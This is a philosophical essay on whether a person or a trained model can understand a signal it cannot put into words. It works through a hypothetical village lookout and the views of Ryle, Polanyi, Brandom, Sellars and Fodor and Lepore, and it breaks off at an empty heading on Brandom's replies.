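# Tacit understanding: can a system grasp what its responses track without being able to state it?

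## What would it be to understand a signal without being able to say what it signals?

Tacit understanding is a grasp of something that a person shows in what she does but does not, and perhaps cannot, put into words. People ride bicycles, recognise faces and speak their first language with little idea of how they do it. Philosophers have discussed such cases since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly under the name "tacit knowledge". Psychologists later studied them in experiments, and computer scientists now ask the same question about trained models. A person, an animal or a machine can respond reliably to some condition, such as a fall in temperature, without being able to say what the condition is. The dispute is over whether it can still understand its own signal.

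A hypothetical lookout stands on a hill above a farming village. Her elders have trained her to call "vek" whenever the air cools quickly. She has no words for temperature, and when asked what sets off her call, she cannot say. We can give her further abilities one at a time and see when it becomes right to say that she understands "vek".

### Four capacities

Suppose first that all the lookout does is call "vek" at the right moments. She is then tracking the cooling, because her responses reliably differ depending on whether it is happening. A thermostat tracks temperature in this sense, and the American philosopher Robert Brandom uses a thermostat and a parrot as examples of reliable responders that understand nothing. Tracking requires nothing more than this, so the lookout could call "vek" and go back to her knitting while the beans freeze.

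Suppose that on hearing "vek" the lookout fetches blankets for the children and hurries the harvest in, and that when a novice calls in still, warm air she tells him he is wrong. She is using the signal flexibly, because she acts on it for different ends and corrects mistaken signals, whether or not she can talk about it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) drew a similar distinction between drill and training. Drill can teach a circus seal complicated tricks, but a recruit trained to shoot and read maps also becomes a judge of his own performance, because he learns what mistakes are and how to correct them. The lookout who corrects the novice is like the recruit in this respect. The distinction is not sharp, though. A thermostat wired to close the shutters as well as light the boiler is hardly more flexible than one that only lights the boiler, because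 both responses are fixed. The lookout's use of the signal is flexible to the degree that she finds new uses for it as new needs come up.

In the next version of the case, she also has a call for quick warming, and she treats "vek" as ruling it out. If another lookout on the same hill gives the warming call while she calls "vek", she concludes that one of them must be mistaken. She takes fresh ice on the trough as a reason to believe a "vek" that she slept through, and she concludes from a "vek" at dusk that the milk will keep. She now has inferential mastery, the practical ability to tell what follows from a claim, what supports it and what it rules out. Ryle thought that nobody properly knows even a plain fact without some ability of this kind. His example is a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a list he once learnt. When told how far the village of Nettlebed is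 from Henley, the man cannot work out how far it is from Oxford. According to Ryle, we would say that he no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley.

Articulation comes last. It means stating in words the condition or rule that one's responses follow. The lookout learns the visitor's vocabulary and says, "I call when it gets colder."

This order is convenient, but the capacities need not develop in it. A child could memorize the sentence "she calls when it gets colder" without being able to draw any conclusion from it or make the call.

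### Two disputes

Whether the lookout understands her signal depends on two separate questions: whether understanding requires inference, and whether it requires articulation. Writers often conflate them because we mostly learn what people infer by listening to them. Someone who thinks understanding requires only inference will credit the lookout with it once she treats "vek" as excluding the warming call, even if she never learns a word for cold. Someone who thinks it requires neither will credit her earlier, when she fetches the blankets. Someone who thinks it requires both will wait until she can say what "vek" signals. The remaining view, that understanding requires articulation but not inference, has little to recommend it, because a speaker who can draw no inferences from a sentence is only reciting it.

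A puzzle of Lewis Carroll's, retold by Ryle, shows why the two questions are distinct. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but fails to see that the conclusion follows. His teacher supplies the missing rule, that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts the rule and recites it with the premises, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can add another rule about how to apply the first, and then another, without end. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference, and that a sharp pupil who has never heard of formal logic may argue well. If he is right, inferring well is itself a skill, and a person may have it without being able to state the rules she uses.

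### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle rejected the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because an inner act of considering propositions steers it. He distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He asked what truths a clever chess player knows that a stupid one doesn't. The clever player might pass on every maxim he can think of, and the stupid player might memorise them all and still play badly, because he fails to see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Learning more propositions would not solve the problem. If every intelligent act required first considering a proposition, that act of considering, which can also be done well or stupidly, would require another before it, and no intelligent act could ever begin.

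Ryle held that it is always possible in principle, if not always in practice, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. His point was that people fish, cook and reason well before anyone extracts the principles. He also rejected the idea that the untaught reasoner knows the logician's formulae "implicitly". He called this a shuffle, because it doesn't explain how the reasoner applies what she implicitly knows. Later philosophers have tried to defend the idea. Martin Davies, for example, ties tacit knowledge of a rule to the causal structure behind a person's responses.

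Many philosophers now think the regress argument is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that the regress needs the premise that using a piece of knowledge means first contemplating it. Carl Ginet's counterexample is a person who leaves a room by automatically turning the knob and pushing the door. She uses her knowledge that this opens the door without contemplating it. In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went further and argued that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. The obvious objection is that a beginner can know this from watching her instructor point at a swimmer, and still be unable to swim. Defenders answer that she must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of representing it that is tied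 to being able to act on it. Critics find this notion obscure and suspect that it reintroduces the skill under another name.

Someone who entirely rejects Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that can still allow that the lookout knows something she cannot put in general terms. On Stanley's view, a boxer who can say only "this is the way I fight against a southpaw", while showing his stance, knows a fact, though he needs a demonstration to convey it. The lookout might likewise know that *this* is when to call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that demanding a verbal account of all factual knowledge seems to confuse knowing how to perform a task with knowing how to explain the performance.

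### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, started *The Tacit Dimension* from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) distinguished focal knowing, which is knowing things by attending to them, from subsidiary knowing, which is knowing things by relying on them while we attend to something else. A blind man using a stick relies on its jerks against his palm while he attends to the kerb at its far end. We often can't name what we rely on, and we perform worse if we attend to it, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers.

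In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) describes an experiment that closely resembles the lookout's case. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but when questioned they could not identify which syllables preceded it. Polanyi wrote that the approaching shock had become the meaning of the syllables to the subject. He was also willing to identify tacit knowing with understanding, provided that understanding includes the practical kind shown in a successful performance.

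In the terms used for the lookout, the experiment shows tracking and a fitting expectation. But it gave the subjects no chance to put the syllables to other uses or to correct anyone else's response, so a critic can accept the result and still deny that it shows understanding. In *Tacit knowledge*, the philosopher Tim Thornton (2020) raises a more general difficulty, which is that tacit knowledge has to be both tacit and knowledge. The more we insist that nobody can say what the lookout knows, the less reason we have to think she knows anything in particular, but if we spell out what she knows, we make it explicit. His solution is to treat tacit knowledge as practical knowledge that its possessor can convey only by demonstrating it in context. He also doubts that we always recognise one thing by relying on another, since it is not obvious, for example, that we rely on anything else to recognise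 a colour.

### Why a thing stays unsaid

The lookout's silence has at least three possible causes, and they bear differently on whether she understands.

The lookout may lack the vocabulary. Thornton describes someone who recognises his own raincoat by the way the sleeve sits against the shoulder. He attends to exactly the features that matter, but can only point to them because he doesn't know the tailor's terms. If vocabulary is the lookout's only problem, teaching her the word "colder" will solve it at once, and her earlier silence was no evidence that she didn't understand the signal.

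The lookout may instead lack access to her own processing. Even with the right word, she will guess wrongly about what prompts her call, saying perhaps that she calls when the crows go quiet. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct introspective access to their higher mental processes. Their subjects were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced them, sometimes unaware of their own response, and sometimes unaware that the stimulus had affected the response. The lookout could be unaware of any of these. The people in the shock experiment seem to have lacked the same access, since the words they needed were the syllables themselves.

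Any statement of what a signal means may also be too long to give. Polanyi observed that any description we can offer of an acquaintance will usually fit millions of other people, yet we could tell him from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and they used even the finished picture as only one clue among others. If "vek" depended on a combination of a hundred slight cues, the lookout might have a word for every cue and still be unable to say what "vek" signals.

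This third cause is easy to suspect where it is absent. A standard example of a skill that can't be stated is telling male from female day-old chicks, which professionals do at about a thousand birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that expert sexers claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years and asked him to circle the part that mattered in a set of pictures. They found a simple contrast in a tiny bump, which is convex in males and flat or concave in females. They then gave novices about a minute of written instruction. The novices' accuracy on 18 pictures rose from 60.5% to 84%, while five professionals averaged 72%. A group that took the test twice without instruction did not improve. After the instruction,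 the novices also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals (the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.82), which suggests that the professionals had been relying on much the same contrast. The comparison with professionals favors the novices, because the pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and professionals normally work on live birds, which they can press to bring out the shape. Still, a skill reputed to take years of practice could largely be captured by a one-sentence rule.

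A short rule can also be useless to the person whose skill it describes. To stay upright on a bicycle leaning at an angle *a*, a rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed. Polanyi gives this formula and remarks that nobody learns to balance by studying it. Whether a rule can be stated briefly, whether the performer can state it, and whether it would help her are separate questions.

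In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge differently, by what it would take to make it explicit. Some is tacit only because people keep secrets or do not realise what a learner needs to hear. Some belongs to the body, and science could in principle make it explicit. The rest belongs to a society's way of life, and Collins sees no present way to make it explicit. He also refuses to credit animals and machines with knowledge, however well they perform, because they do not share our social and intentional life. On his view, the lookout may therefore know what she is doing when an equally reliable device does not, and her inability to explain it is irrelevant to that difference.

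### Trained models

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers run it on examples, measure how far its outputs miss the target, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error. No programmer writes down the resulting rule. A language model is first trained this way to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It can then learn a new task in two ways. A user can put worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt. Or a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change the weights so that it can perform the task without examples in the prompt.

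Success at a task doesn't establish what a model has grasped, because different rules can give the same answers. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model to label hourly weather logs "vek" whenever the temperature has dropped quickly, and it labels new logs almost perfectly. If most of the quick drops in the training logs came at dusk, the model may be tracking the time of day instead. Testing it on a log with a cold front at noon would distinguish those two rules, but would not rule out a third based on wind. Even if the model tracks only temperature, separate tests are needed to find out whether it treats "vek" as excluding a rise in temperature and whether it can state its rule.

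Unlike the lookout, the model was trained on text full of words for temperature, so if it fails to state the rule, the reason will rarely be a lack of vocabulary. But that text also contains many plausible sentences about weather, and the model may produce the right one for reasons unrelated to how it chooses its labels.

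## Why do some philosophers hold that understanding requires inference?

Inferentialism is the view that the role of a claim or concept in inference fixes its content, even for words like "red". Its best-known defender today is Robert Brandom, who took much of it from an earlier American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89). Observation is a hard case for anyone who thinks that understanding requires inference, because a person who sees a ball and says "This is red" doesn't work anything out, and neither does the lookout when she calls "vek".

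Most philosophers since Descartes have started from the idea that a thought or a word represents something, and used what it represents to explain which inferences are good. Brandom finds a minority tradition in Spinoza and Leibniz that starts from inference instead. On this approach, an idea is about something for a person because of what she can conclude from it and what would lead her to it.

### Reliable sorting

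In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the first chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom compares a person who reports a red ball with a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees and a parrot trained to say "That's red" when something red is in view. All three respond reliably to their surroundings. So does a lump of iron, which rusts in damp air but not in dry air and in that sense sorts its surroundings into two kinds. If reliable sorting were enough for understanding, iron would understand dampness. The person must therefore have something that the iron, the thermostat and the parrot lack.

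A parrot and a human reporter can both say "That's red" on the same occasions. Brandom, following Sellars, holds that the reporter understands her response because she can reason with it, while the parrot cannot. She can tell that "That's red" follows from "That's scarlet", entails "That's colored" and rules out "That's green". Brandom thinks that saying she is aware of the red and the parrot is not explains nothing, because "aware" here only means that she understands her response. He describes her ability to reason as a kind of know-how. She has to be able to tell good inferences from bad ones in practice, but she doesn't have to state what makes them good.

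He also imagines a perfect tester for an unknown property, "gleeb", which lights up when and only when someone holds it to a gleeb thing. With this device you could sort things into gleeb and non-gleeb without error. But if you told your neighbors that their house was gleeb, you would not know whether that was good news or a reason to move out.

Another of Brandom's cases is closer to the lookout, because the responder is a person. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, he supposes that someone could train him to sort pottery fragments into two piles, which he labels "ping" and "pong". He puts every Toltec piece in the "ping" pile and every Aztec piece in the "pong" pile, though he has neither concept. If his trainer then told him to say "Toltec" and "Aztec" instead, he would apply both words correctly and still not grasp them. The same is true of the lookout who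 only calls. If a visitor taught her to shout "colder" instead of "vek", she would understand no more than before.

Inference also helps to settle what a report is about. Brandom describes a physicist who looks into a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails, and reports a mu meson. His report depends on a chain of events that includes the meson, a hooked vapor trail and an image on his retina, and he responds reliably to all of them. He is reporting the meson because of what he takes to follow from his report, for example that the thing is much smaller than a finger. That would not follow from its being a hooked vapor trail. The lookout's calls also track several things, including falling temperature, the goose pimples on her arms and perhaps mist in the valley. Her tracking doesn't settle which of these she is reporting. If she concludes from "vek" that the milk will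 keep, that is some reason to think she is reporting on the air rather than her arms.

The iron example proves that sorting isn't enough for understanding, but not that inference is what must be added. Someone could say that flexible use is enough. In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom admits that one might distinguish understanding from mere sorting in some other way, but he knows of no plausible alternative.

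It isn't obvious what Brandom should say about the lookout who fetches blankets and corrects the novice. He counts practical conclusions among the things that follow from a claim, so fetching blankets could be the start of inferential mastery. But he also thinks that understanding a claim takes more than knowing its consequences. A recruit may know that a soldier who is AWOL (absent without leave) is liable to arrest, but he doesn't understand the charge if he has no idea what makes a soldier AWOL. Brandom would want the lookout to treat "vek" as a claim that evidence can support and that can conflict with other claims. She does this only in the version where she also has a call for warming.

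### Inferences that depend on what the words mean

Most of the inferences Brandom has in mind are what Sellars called material inferences. From "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" we can infer that Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh. From seeing lightning now, we can infer that we will soon hear thunder. These inferences are good because of what "west", "east", "lightning" and "thunder" mean, not because of their logical form. A person needs no training in logic to grasp "west", but she has not grasped it if she accepts that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton and then wonders on which side of Pittsburgh Princeton lies.

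A common reply is that these inferences are abbreviated. Someone who says "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" has left out the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet", and adding it makes the inference good by its form alone. Brandom calls this the formalist approach and, like Sellars, rejects it. On this approach, everyone who reasons about rain has an implicit grasp of logic, but the only evidence for this is that they can tell good inferences about rain from bad ones. Brandom asks what we gain by crediting them with more than that ability.

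He adds that we can define formal goodness in terms of material goodness, but not the reverse. A good inference is good because of its logical form if it stays good however we consistently replace its non-logical words. "The hens are wet and the hens are cross, so the hens are cross" stays good under any such replacement, but "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" becomes a bad inference if we replace "streets" with "ovens".

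Brandom takes his test for sameness of content from the early work of the German logician Gottlob Frege. Two claims have the same conceptual content if replacing one with the other never turns a good inference into a bad one. Frege's example was "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea", which keeps the same content if we put it in the passive and make the Persians its subject.

If grasping a concept means mastering some of its inferential relations to other concepts, nobody can grasp just one. Brandom compares a lone concept to "the sound of one hand clapping". For the same reason, no language could consist entirely of observation reports. The lookout cannot understand "vek" if it is the only thing she can say or think. She does not, however, need to be able to track what it reports. An old man who has lost the feeling in his skin may no longer be able to make the call, though he still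 knows what follows from it. Brandom accepts that someone can understand an individual concept this way, but he denies that a whole language could work like this, because people must at least be able to respond to one another's words.

This view leaves open how many inferences a person must master, and Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object to making concepts depend on one another at all. Brandom replies that understanding comes in degrees, with no fixed point at which it starts. A metallurgist, for example, understands "tellurium" better than he does. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who says "The house is on fire" has not really claimed anything, because he can't tell what would follow or what would count as evidence. If a five-year-old said it, we would ask how she knows and what we should do. Brandom thinks the community decides when a speaker is competent enough to be answerable for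 what she says, much as it decides at what age a signature on a loan is binding.

This answer is not entirely satisfying. Brandom says that some seventeen-year-olds may understand a loan better than some twenty-two-year-olds, even though only the older ones can sign. If so, what a person understands can differ from what the community recognizes, and we may still want to know what the person understands. The difficulty is greater in cases without a settled custom, such as language models.

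### Why some rules must go unstated

The formalist's missing premise leads to the puzzle that Ryle retold with a pupil and a teacher. In the original, Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has the two racers discuss a piece of Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

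The Tortoise accepts the premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Like Ryle's pupil, he grants each further rule he is offered, starting with C (if A and B are true, Z must be true), and still doesn't accept Z. When Achilles insists that logic now forces him to accept it, the Tortoise says that this too is worth writing down, and Achilles adds it to his notebook. Some months later, the Tortoise thinks they have reached step one thousand and one, with several million to come.

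The Tortoise treats each rule as another premise, but no one can draw a conclusion just by adding premises. A reasoner must therefore follow at least one rule that she hasn't first stated and accepted.

Carroll left readers to work out the moral of his dialogue for themselves. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that nobody published a response to it during his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

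Brandom mentions the puzzle as a problem that formalism creates. Someone who adds "If it is raining, the streets will be wet" as a premise still has to infer from her premises that the streets will be wet. If she can do that without first stating a rule, it seems she could have inferred it directly from the fact that it is raining.

Carroll's puzzle rules out one way of testing whether the lookout understands "vek". If understanding required her to be able to state every rule she reasons by before she used it, nobody would understand anything. The regress is no argument against the more modest demand that she be able to say what "vek" signals. It also doesn't prove that any particular rule is impossible to state, since Achilles states every rule he needs, and it doesn't settle whether a reasoner who states no rule still has one in some tacit form.

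### What the word "if" is for

Brandom argues that even if people can reason without stating their rules, they need words like "if" to make their inferences explicit. This view, which he finds in Frege's first book on logic (1879), is called logical expressivism. Before a community has the word "if", its members can make an inference or refuse to make it, but they can't say that it is a good one. Once they have the word, they can state the inference as a claim and argue about it. Similarly, "not" lets people say that two claims are incompatible, where before they could only treat them as incompatible.

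The word "if" lets people state an inference they already make, and then defend it or give it up. Suppose the lookout's village has no such word. After a "vek" at dusk, the lookout leaves the milk out and the novice brings it back in. They can express their disagreement only by moving the milk. Once they have the word, she can say, "If it is vek at dusk, the milk will keep," and he can answer that it went sour on the night of the storm.

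Putting an inference into words can be important because people make some bad inferences without noticing. Brandom borrows an example from the English philosopher Michael Dummett, the old insult "Boche". A speaker applies it to people because they are German, and infers that they are cruel. A critic can't object that there are no Boche, because that would mean denying that there are Germans. But she can state the inference, "If someone is German, he is cruel", which shows what is wrong with the word. Brandom sees this kind of criticism as a large part of being rational. It requires putting inferences into words, but people can already use the concepts being criticized.

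For Brandom, then, the lookout understands "vek" if she has inferential mastery of it. To make the call herself, she also needs to track the cooling. The flexible uses he cares about are those that involve drawing conclusions, and she doesn't have to be able to state what follows from "vek" or what sets it off. This doesn't mean that he would credit a creature without language with understanding, because he thinks a claim is something that other people can challenge and the speaker has to answer for. The lookout must be able to respond when someone asks why she called, even if she only points to the ice on the trough.

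### Sellars's stricter condition

Sellars asked when an observation report expresses knowledge. Understanding a report is different, since a person can understand "It is raining in Lima" without knowing whether it is raining there. But his answer is relevant here because it requires the observer to know something about her own reports.

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars rejects the proposal that "This is green" expresses knowledge if the speaker tends to say it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. A speaker who met only this condition would be like a good thermometer, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* points out, may be highly reliable but has no knowledge.

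Sellars thinks that a report must have authority, which means that we can infer from a speaker's saying "This is green" that something green is there. The speaker's reliability is enough to give the report this authority, but she must also recognise the authority herself, which Sellars calls the decisive hurdle. To do so, she needs the concepts of green and of saying "This is green", and a concept of the conditions in which such reports are trustworthy. She must also know that her saying it in those conditions is a reliable sign of something green. Sellars adds that even a lot of know-how can't meet this requirement, because she has to know a general fact.

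His story of John, who sells neckties, illustrates how this knowledge is useful. After John installs electric lights in his shop, he finds that ties he calls green indoors often turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green" instead of "It is green". On Brandom's reading, John is showing that he is inclined to call the tie green, without making any claim. Coates and de Vries (2010), in *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*, argue that Sellars's text doesn't support this reading, and that it would make Sellars's analysis of such sentences incoherent. On either reading, the lookout could learn the same caution. If she notices that she feels like calling "vek" whenever she steps away from the fire, she can wait a minute before calling.

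Sellars's condition seems to make it impossible to begin acquiring knowledge. To know by looking that a leaf is green, Jones must know that his reports of green are reliable. Presumably he learned this by observing many occasions when he said "green" and something green was there. But those observations were knowledge only if he already knew that his reports were reliable, which would have required still earlier observations, and so on without end.

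Sellars replies that Jones must know now that he is reliable, but needn't have known it as a child, when he said "green" in front of green things out of habit. Those early responses were not yet knowledge. Now that he has the concept, he can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence of his reliability. It is quite ordinary to remember a fact that one didn't know at the time. For example, a woman may remember that a customs officer boarded her train when she was four, although all she noticed then was a man in a grey coat.

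This reply rests on Sellars's view that when we call something knowledge, we are placing it in what he calls "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing an event in someone's head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a person could pick up the necessary habits one at a time through ordinary causes, but that it is correct to say she knows things only when she has enough of these habits, connected in the right way. On this view, the first pieces of knowledge can arrive together, so each doesn't have to rest on an earlier one, as the regress assumed.

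According to Sellars, the lookout knows by observation that the air is cooling only if she also knows that her calls are a reliable sign of it, at least when she is outdoors, awake and away from the fire. He therefore requires tracking, inferential mastery and some articulation, because she must be able to justify her call. She may not need the visitor's vocabulary to do so. She could say, "When I call vek, it is vek, and you will find ice on the trough by morning." She also doesn't have to say which cues she relies on. A chicken-sexer who can cite his record has a reason to trust his judgement, even if he has no idea how he does it.

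### Letting someone else vouch for the report

Brandom thinks an observer can sometimes know without meeting Sellars's condition. He imagines an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec pieces from Aztec ones just by looking. She doesn't trust this ability, and never reports a result until she has used a microscope and done chemical tests. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that her first impressions are reliable. When a piece she took for Toltec turns out to be Toltec, it seems reasonable for them to say she knew it before she did the tests.

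In saying this, her colleagues attribute a belief to her, treat her as entitled to it and accept it themselves. Taking her to be reliable means being willing to infer that a piece is Toltec from her belief that it is. Sellars required the observer to be able to make this inference about her own reports, but Brandom lets her colleagues make it instead.

Cases like this are rare, because most reliable people find out that they are reliable. The expert would then have a reason for her belief, and Sellars would have no objection. We need someone who is reliable and doesn't think so, such as a trainee chicken-sexer who hasn't yet noticed that he has got the hang of it. (Brandom also repeats a story that chicken-sexers really go by smell, although they think they go by sight. This is probably wrong, since Biederman and Shiffrar raised novices' scores on pictures with a written rule about shape.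 The trainee's case doesn't depend on it.)

Brandom grants that it is irresponsible of the expert to believe a piece is Toltec if she doesn't trust her own eye, but he says that irresponsible beliefs are still beliefs. People who hold something on faith have beliefs they can't give reasons for, and he sees no reason not to call those beliefs knowledge if they turned out to be true and to come from a reliable source.

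Brandom allows that someone can know something without being able to give a reason for it, but he does not think that all knowledge could be like this. In a community where nobody could ever give a reason for a belief, nobody could take anyone to be reliable, because taking someone to be reliable gives you a reason to believe what they say. Its members might respond reliably to the world and to each other, as instruments do, but none of them would rely on anyone else's responses. Brandom doubts that they would have beliefs at all, because a belief is something that can serve as a premise or a conclusion. The man who sorts pieces of pottery into "ping" and "pong" may be as accurate as the pottery expert, but only the expert believes that a piece is Toltec and knows what follows if it is. The sorter's colleagues therefore have no belief of his to vouch for. Brandom still holds that understanding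 a claim requires inference, even when knowing it does not require being able to give a reason.

His amendment also helps with a puzzle from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A man looks at a real barn and calls it a barn, unaware that it is the only one in a county with 999 convincing fake barn fronts. He is an unreliable judge of barns within the county, but he is reliable within the state if all its other counties have only real barns, and unreliable again within the country if most of it is full of fakes. Brandom argues that no fact about the world makes one of these areas the right one for judging his reliability. The person assessing him can make different inferences, depending on which facts about his location she uses as a premise. Similarly, the lookout might be reliable over the year but hopeless in the week when the wind blows off the snowfields. A farmer who hears her that week has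 to decide which record to use before he covers his beans.

Suppose the lookout draws the right conclusions from "vek" but has so little confidence in herself that she always checks the trough. Elders who have kept count of her calls can say that she knew the air was cooling before she checked. On Brandom's amended account, she needs tracking and inferential mastery but not articulation. The elders need an opinion about her reliability, but she doesn't.

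McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, rejects this amendment. He argues that we don't need facts outside the observer's awareness to justify her belief, because her experience can give her a justification of her own as well as cause the belief. If he is right, the lookout's justification depends on what she herself can appeal to when she feels the air change, not on the elders' records.

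Sellars became less strict about a related question, whether thought requires language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied in his early work that creatures without language can think, but in a late essay he allowed that animals can make material inferences, such as from smoke here to fire nearby. He held that only humans can reason from an explicit principle, such as "Wherever there's smoke, there's fire", because this requires symbols for "if", "all" and "some". By this later standard, the lookout's inference from "vek" to the milk might not require language.

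McDowell still sees an important difference between animals and people who can speak. An animal that runs from a predator is responding to something that is in fact a reason to run. But it can't step back from its inclination to run and ask whether it ought to have that inclination, so it isn't responding to the danger *as* a reason. The lookout steps back when she feels the urge to call beside the fire and asks herself whether to trust that urge.

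## Can someone understand a signal without drawing inferences from it?

Brandom knows of no plausible way to tell understanding from reliable sorting except by inference. The lookout who fetches blankets and corrects the novice seems to offer one, because she puts her signal to use. The argument in her favour goes like this:

1. The lookout's calls track quick cooling.
2. She acts on "vek" for different ends and corrects people who call it by mistake.
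3. We explain this better by crediting her with a grasp of what "vek" signals than by crediting her with a bare reflex.
4. She cannot state that "vek" goes with cooling.
5. Therefore, a person can understand a signal without being able to state what it signals.

Brandom could accept this conclusion, because he requires the lookout to reason with "vek" but not to be able to say what sets it off. To use the argument against him, we would have to add that she draws no inferences from the call, and it is difficult to add that without undermining the explanation of her behaviour.

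### Testing the premises

We can grant that the lookout's calls track the cooling, though only in some places. Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, a review of *Articulating Reasons*, point out that thermometers don't work on the sun or near absolute zero, but that it is still rational to trust one's reading in a hot room. On their view, reliability is a relation between an instrument, the thing it measures and the circumstances of its use. The lookout's calls are therefore reliable on the hill even though they are unreliable beside the fire.

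It is harder to show that she uses the signal flexibly, because the elders might have taught her each of her responses, including scolding any novice who calls in warm air. To rule this out, we would need to see her do something fitting that nobody taught her. For example, the village might buy its first beehives in spring, and at the next "vek" she might throw sacking over them.

The words "acts on" and "corrects" also assume a good deal. Fodor and Lepore (2007) remark in *Brandom Beleaguered*, a later reply to Brandom, that a person who doesn't touch a hot stove has not necessarily avoided touching it, and that saying "lightning" when the sky flashes doesn't amount to applying the word to the flash. In the same way, the lookout may make a cross noise at the novice without correcting him. She corrects him only if she takes him to have got something wrong, and this is part of what the argument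 was supposed to prove. If we describe the exchange neutrally, we can say only that he calls, she makes a noise, and he stops. The argument then depends entirely on how well a grasp of the signal explains what she does.

What Sellars called pattern-governed behaviour is a stronger rival to that explanation than a bare reflex. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, explains that such behaviour shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to produce it, not because anyone intends the pattern. For example, natural selection has shaped the dances bees use to direct one another to food, and a dance can be correct even though no bee is trying to follow a rule. Sellars also allowed that a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour. The elders' training could make the lookout's calls correct or mistaken in this way, even if she grasped nothing. But their training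 doesn't explain the sacking on the hives, since there were no hives when they trained her. Here it seems better to say that she grasps something.

What she grasps is less clear. Fodor and Lepore observe that behaviour that fits one rule also fits every equivalent rule, even though the person may grasp only one of them. If cooling on this hill always brings a risk of frost, everything the lookout does will fit both "vek means the air is cooling" and "vek means frost may come". To explain the sacking, we need only suppose that she connects "vek" with harm to things that need warmth. An inferentialist will say that this connection is an inference.

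Her inability to state the correlation matters most if she lacks more than the words for it. Even if she has no idea that temperature prompts her call, we can still say that she understands what the call means for the bees and the beans. So a lookout who finds new uses for her signal can understand it without being able to state what it tracks, but we have no reason yet to think that she finds those uses without inference.

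### Thinking about cold before reasoning about it

Fodor and Lepore argue that understanding comes before inference. On their view, which they call Semantic Cartesianism, having the concept of a dog means being able to think about dogs as such, and reasoning about dogs comes later. In their 2007 reply, they add that there could be minds that can "think of" things without being able to "think that" anything is so. A lookout with such a mind could think of the cold without judging that it was getting colder. She couldn't draw any conclusions because she would have no premises to draw them from.

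Their argument for this order starts from the idea that good inferences preserve truth. Truth is a relation between symbols and the world, so Fodor and Lepore think that nobody can explain inference without bringing in the world. Speakers can also make and understand endless new sentences. They can do this, on Fodor and Lepore's view, only because the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words, which in the basic cases refer to objects. Brandom appeals to Kant and Frege, who held that judgments are the smallest things we can reason with. Fodor and Lepore reply that judgments may still have concepts as their parts. (A wall may be the smallest thing that keeps sheep in, and people still build it out of stones.)

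Fodor and Lepore also ask Brandom which inferences make up a concept. Purely logical inferences aren't enough, because "That's a cat" and "That's a mat" have the same logical form. The usual answer is that the analytic inferences matter, the ones that are good because of meaning alone, such as the inference from "cat" to "animal". But Brandom wants to explain meaning by inference, so he can't use meaning to pick out the inferences. When he says that a metallurgist understands "tellurium" better than he does, Fodor and Lepore reply that she simply knows more about tellurium, and that he hasn't said what makes her concept the same one he is struggling to grasp.

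Brandom includes material inferences, such as the one from lightning to thunder. According to Fodor and Lepore, the laws of meteorology make this inference good, regardless of what any linguistic community thinks. People don't know most such facts. If grasping a concept required mastering every good material inference that involves it, they conclude, "then only God has any concepts".

The lookout can infer from "vek" at dusk that the milk will keep. She may not know that crickets chirp more slowly in cooler air, or that sound travels more slowly through it. If understanding "vek" requires all these inferences, neither she nor anyone else understands it. If it requires only some of them, Brandom should be able to say which.

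### Brandom's answers

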